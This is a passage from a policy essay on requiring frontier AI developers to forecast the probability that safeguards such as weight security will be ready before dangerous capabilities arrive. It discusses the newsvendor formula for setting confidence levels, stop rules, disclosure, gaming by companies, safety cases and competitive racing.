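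| Stage | Median time to threshold | Median time to security | Readiness probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's forecast | 20 months | 10 months | 87% |
| Estimator's forecast | 18 months | 12 months | 67% |
| Alder almost triples its resources for security | 18 months | 9 months | 78% |
| Alder also halves capability research | 22 months | 9 months | 84% |
| Six months later, with both on schedule | 16 months | 3 months | 97% |

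The last three rows keep the estimator's proportional uncertainty and borrow the effects of extra resources and slower research from the two models described above. Those models cover safety research, not security engineering, so the effects are only illustrative. Under these assumptions, Alder stays below 90 per cent even after taking every measure short of a halt, mainly because the capability could arrive very early. It must therefore postpone its next large training run for up to six months, until the security is nearly finished. Alder's own forecast was only three percentage points below the requirement, so without the second estimate it could have met the rule with a minor change of plan.

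### Choosing the required level

The 90 per cent in the specimen is a placeholder. To choose a level properly, a regulator has to compare the harm from a late safeguard with the cost of an early one. Let C_u be the loss for each month in which the capability exists without the safeguard. Let C_w be the cost of each month by which the safeguard comes before the capability, including idle staff and any progress the developer gave up. If P is the readiness probability, the best level follows from asking whether the developer should plan to finish slightly later:

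1. With probability 1 − P the safeguard was going to be late anyway, and the extra time costs C_u a month.
2. With probability P the safeguard was going to be early, and the extra time saves C_w a month.
3. Finishing later is worthwhile as long as P × C_w is larger than (1 − P) × C_u. At the best date the two are equal.

Solving for P gives

P = C_u / (C_u + C_w)

Economists call this the newsvendor formula, because a shop can also use it to decide how many newspapers to order when it does not know how many it will sell. The best confidence level is 90 per cent if an unprotected month does nine times as much harm as a month of waiting, and 99 per cent if it does ninety-nine times as much. Any chosen level also implies a ratio of harms, so a regulator that copied NASA's 70 per cent would be treating an unprotected month as only 2.3 times as bad as a month of waiting.

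That ratio looks much too low for a dangerous capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that safety policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than preparing too soon. It gives no ratio, and the right one depends on whose losses count. Suppose waiting costs a company $50 million a month, and each unprotected month brings a 1 per cent chance of a theft that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a month, 20 times the cost of waiting, so the best confidence level is about 95 per cent. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the best level for the company is 67 per cent. This gap is a strong reason for a regulator to set the level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise consider regulators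 the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that losses build up steadily, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Suppose instead that any lateness causes a single loss, L, and that the developer can choose the finishing date exactly. Finishing a month later saves C_w but adds an expected loss of L times the chance that the capability arrives during that month. The developer should finish before the monthly chance of arrival rises above C_w/L.

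With a waiting cost of $50 million a month and a loss of $10 billion, the limit is 0.5 per cent a month. If the median forecast for the capability is 18 months, with an 80 per cent range of 9 to 36 months, the monthly chance of its arrival passes that limit after about four months. With the estimator's wider range of 6 to 54 months, it passes the limit after about a month and a half. The two forecasts have the same median, so the deadline depends almost entirely on the extreme early end of the range, where forecasters have the least evidence.

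The calculation stops being useful for a loss as large as human extinction. As C_u grows, the best confidence level approaches 100 per cent, which no project can guarantee. A developer could meet that level only by waiting until the safeguard exists before building the capability.

Other industries limit the probability of disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. An AI regulator could derive a readiness requirement from a similar limit. If it accepted a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each threshold, and thought an unprotected model had a one in 100 chance of causing one, it would have to require 99 per cent confidence that safeguards would be ready in time.

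No developer could prove that it had met such a demand. A company that was actually ready 95 per cent of the time would still have a better than one in three chance of passing 20 thresholds without a failure, and a developer will face far fewer than 20 before we need to know whether it meets the demand. For catastrophic harm, a rule that stops the developer is therefore worth more than raising the required confidence by a few percentage points.

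### Disclosure, a minimum and a stop rule

A legislature could adopt the whole specimen or only parts of it.

| Form | What the developer must do | What a readiness probability of 67% means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | State the probability and the reasons for it | A 33% chance of a period without the safeguard | The developer can disclose a low figure and carry on |
| Required minimum | Also change its plans if the figure is too low | The same, until the new plan improves it | Pressure to produce a figure that passes |
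| Minimum with a stop rule | Also halt if the capability arrives first | A 33% chance of a halt | Pressure to deny that a model has reached the threshold |

Disclosure is the least burdensome form of requirement and the easiest to evade. When American weapons programmes had to explain their confidence levels, many used the same stock sentence. Requiring three percentiles for each date would make stock answers harder to give, and investors and insurers could question the figures even if the regulator did nothing. A required minimum confidence level forces a developer to act early, while extra staff can still help, but it also gives estimators a target.

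A stop rule changes what the probability measures. In Alder's case, the estimator saw a 33 per cent chance that the capability would arrive before the security, with an average wait of almost six months if it did. Without a stop rule, someone could steal the dangerous, poorly secured model during that time. A firm stop rule would turn most of that period of exposure into a delay. Some exposure would remain, because a model can cross the threshold weeks before a test detects it, and a halt at Alder does not affect its rivals.

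A firm stop also can't supply a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. The AI Futures Project considered a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adopts judgements that imply this regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent.

### False precision and gaming

Critics could reasonably object that "67 per cent" implies knowledge that nobody has. Koessler and colleagues similarly call estimates of harm from AI highly unreliable, and recommend letting them inform decisions but not determine them.

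A readiness probability is somewhat easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe, because it concerns two events that testers can date, whereas a catastrophe may have no precedent. But forecasters have been badly wrong about capabilities, so the objection has force. The specimen allows for this by limiting how the estimate is used. A low probability obliges the developer to prepare, but a high one never permits a release, because the safeguard must still pass its test. An estimate that is too low therefore wastes some of the developer's money or time, and the stop rule still applies if the estimate is too high. Publishing both estimates would also help, because a gap as wide as that between 87 and 67 per cent would show readers that the figures are not accurate to the percentage point.

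Gaming is harder to address. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, although they also think a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalise whatever risk it is already taking. A second estimator and a locked record prevent the simplest manipulation, but they do not help if the developer controls the evidence the estimator sees or if the estimator hopes to work for the developer later. The regulator would need the power to inspect test results and project schedules directly, and should pay the estimator from a levy on all developers.

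### Whether a safety case makes the forecast unnecessary

A developer could skip the forecast and prove that each risky step is safe before taking it. OpenAI moved in this direction on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

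OpenAI's guidelines contain several of the protections that NASA's process lacked. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI must also be prepared to pause all affected runs at once if it discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, and auditors get enough access to check the case's claims.

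With this approach, unlike a forecast, a bad prediction about next year cannot do much damage, because a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, as Buhl and colleagues explain. If a government could have only a stop rule or a readiness probability, it should choose the stop rule, because a probability alone does not require a developer to stop.

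However, a safety case is about a particular system at a particular time. OpenAI's leaders can use one in March to decide that a run is not safe enough to continue, but it does not help them see the previous June that they need to hire more security engineers. Without that warning, they have to use their veto when the computers are booked and the release date is close, which is when executives overruled the two employees. The more often a company expects to fail its own review, the more it needs to forecast when it will pass.

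Safety cases may also give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and find little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. The reviewers may therefore have to choose between approving a weak argument and requiring a long pause, and a forecast would show the company at which thresholds they are likely to face that choice.

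OpenAI could easily combine the two methods by asking each person who writes a dissent report for one more number, the probability that the safety case for the next, more capable model will be ready before that model is.

### Secrecy

A published forecast would show competitors when a company expects its next breakthrough and show thieves how long they have before its security improves. Anthropic has already withheld forecasts of its models' scores because they might help other developers move faster.

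Most of the benefit does not require immediate publication. The regulator and the estimator need the details, and the European AI Office already receives companies' unredacted frameworks. The public could see a rounded probability for each broad type of risk, without dates. A very low figure for weight security could still attract attackers, so the regulator might delay publishing it.

A developer should have to publish its original forecasts once the safeguard is working. By then they are of little use to a thief, but outsiders can still use them to judge how good the developer's estimates were. Permanent secrecy would prevent this. The US Defense Department keeps its intelligence thresholds secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings have ever come in time. Earlier disclosure has benefits too. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* points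 out that schools, employment services and others can prepare more easily if they know what is coming.

### High confidence in a race

The most serious practical objection is that no company can insist on 90 per cent confidence while its rivals accept less. Alder would have to halve its research and then postpone a training run for up to six months. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading developers are only about a year ahead of their foreign rival. A single company that used half of that lead on one safeguard might lose the lead to a competitor with worse security.

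But racing makes safeguards harder to finish. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at any given level for safety work before stronger ones replace them. Competition also draws people and computers away from safety work. A company that races to stay ahead of a careless rival may therefore reach the threshold first and be no better prepared.

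A rule that applied to all developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, and that OpenAI believed its own recent pause had hurt its competitive position. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check, so nobody can yet calculate the probability that safeguards will be ready for it.

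Until such a rule exists, the newsvendor formula can show how much a race should lower the required level. If competition raised the cost of waiting in the earlier example from $50 million to $250 million a month, the best level would fall from 95 to 80 per cent. A developer could use this argument to ask the regulator for a lower minimum, but it would have to supply and defend its own estimate of what a month's delay costs.
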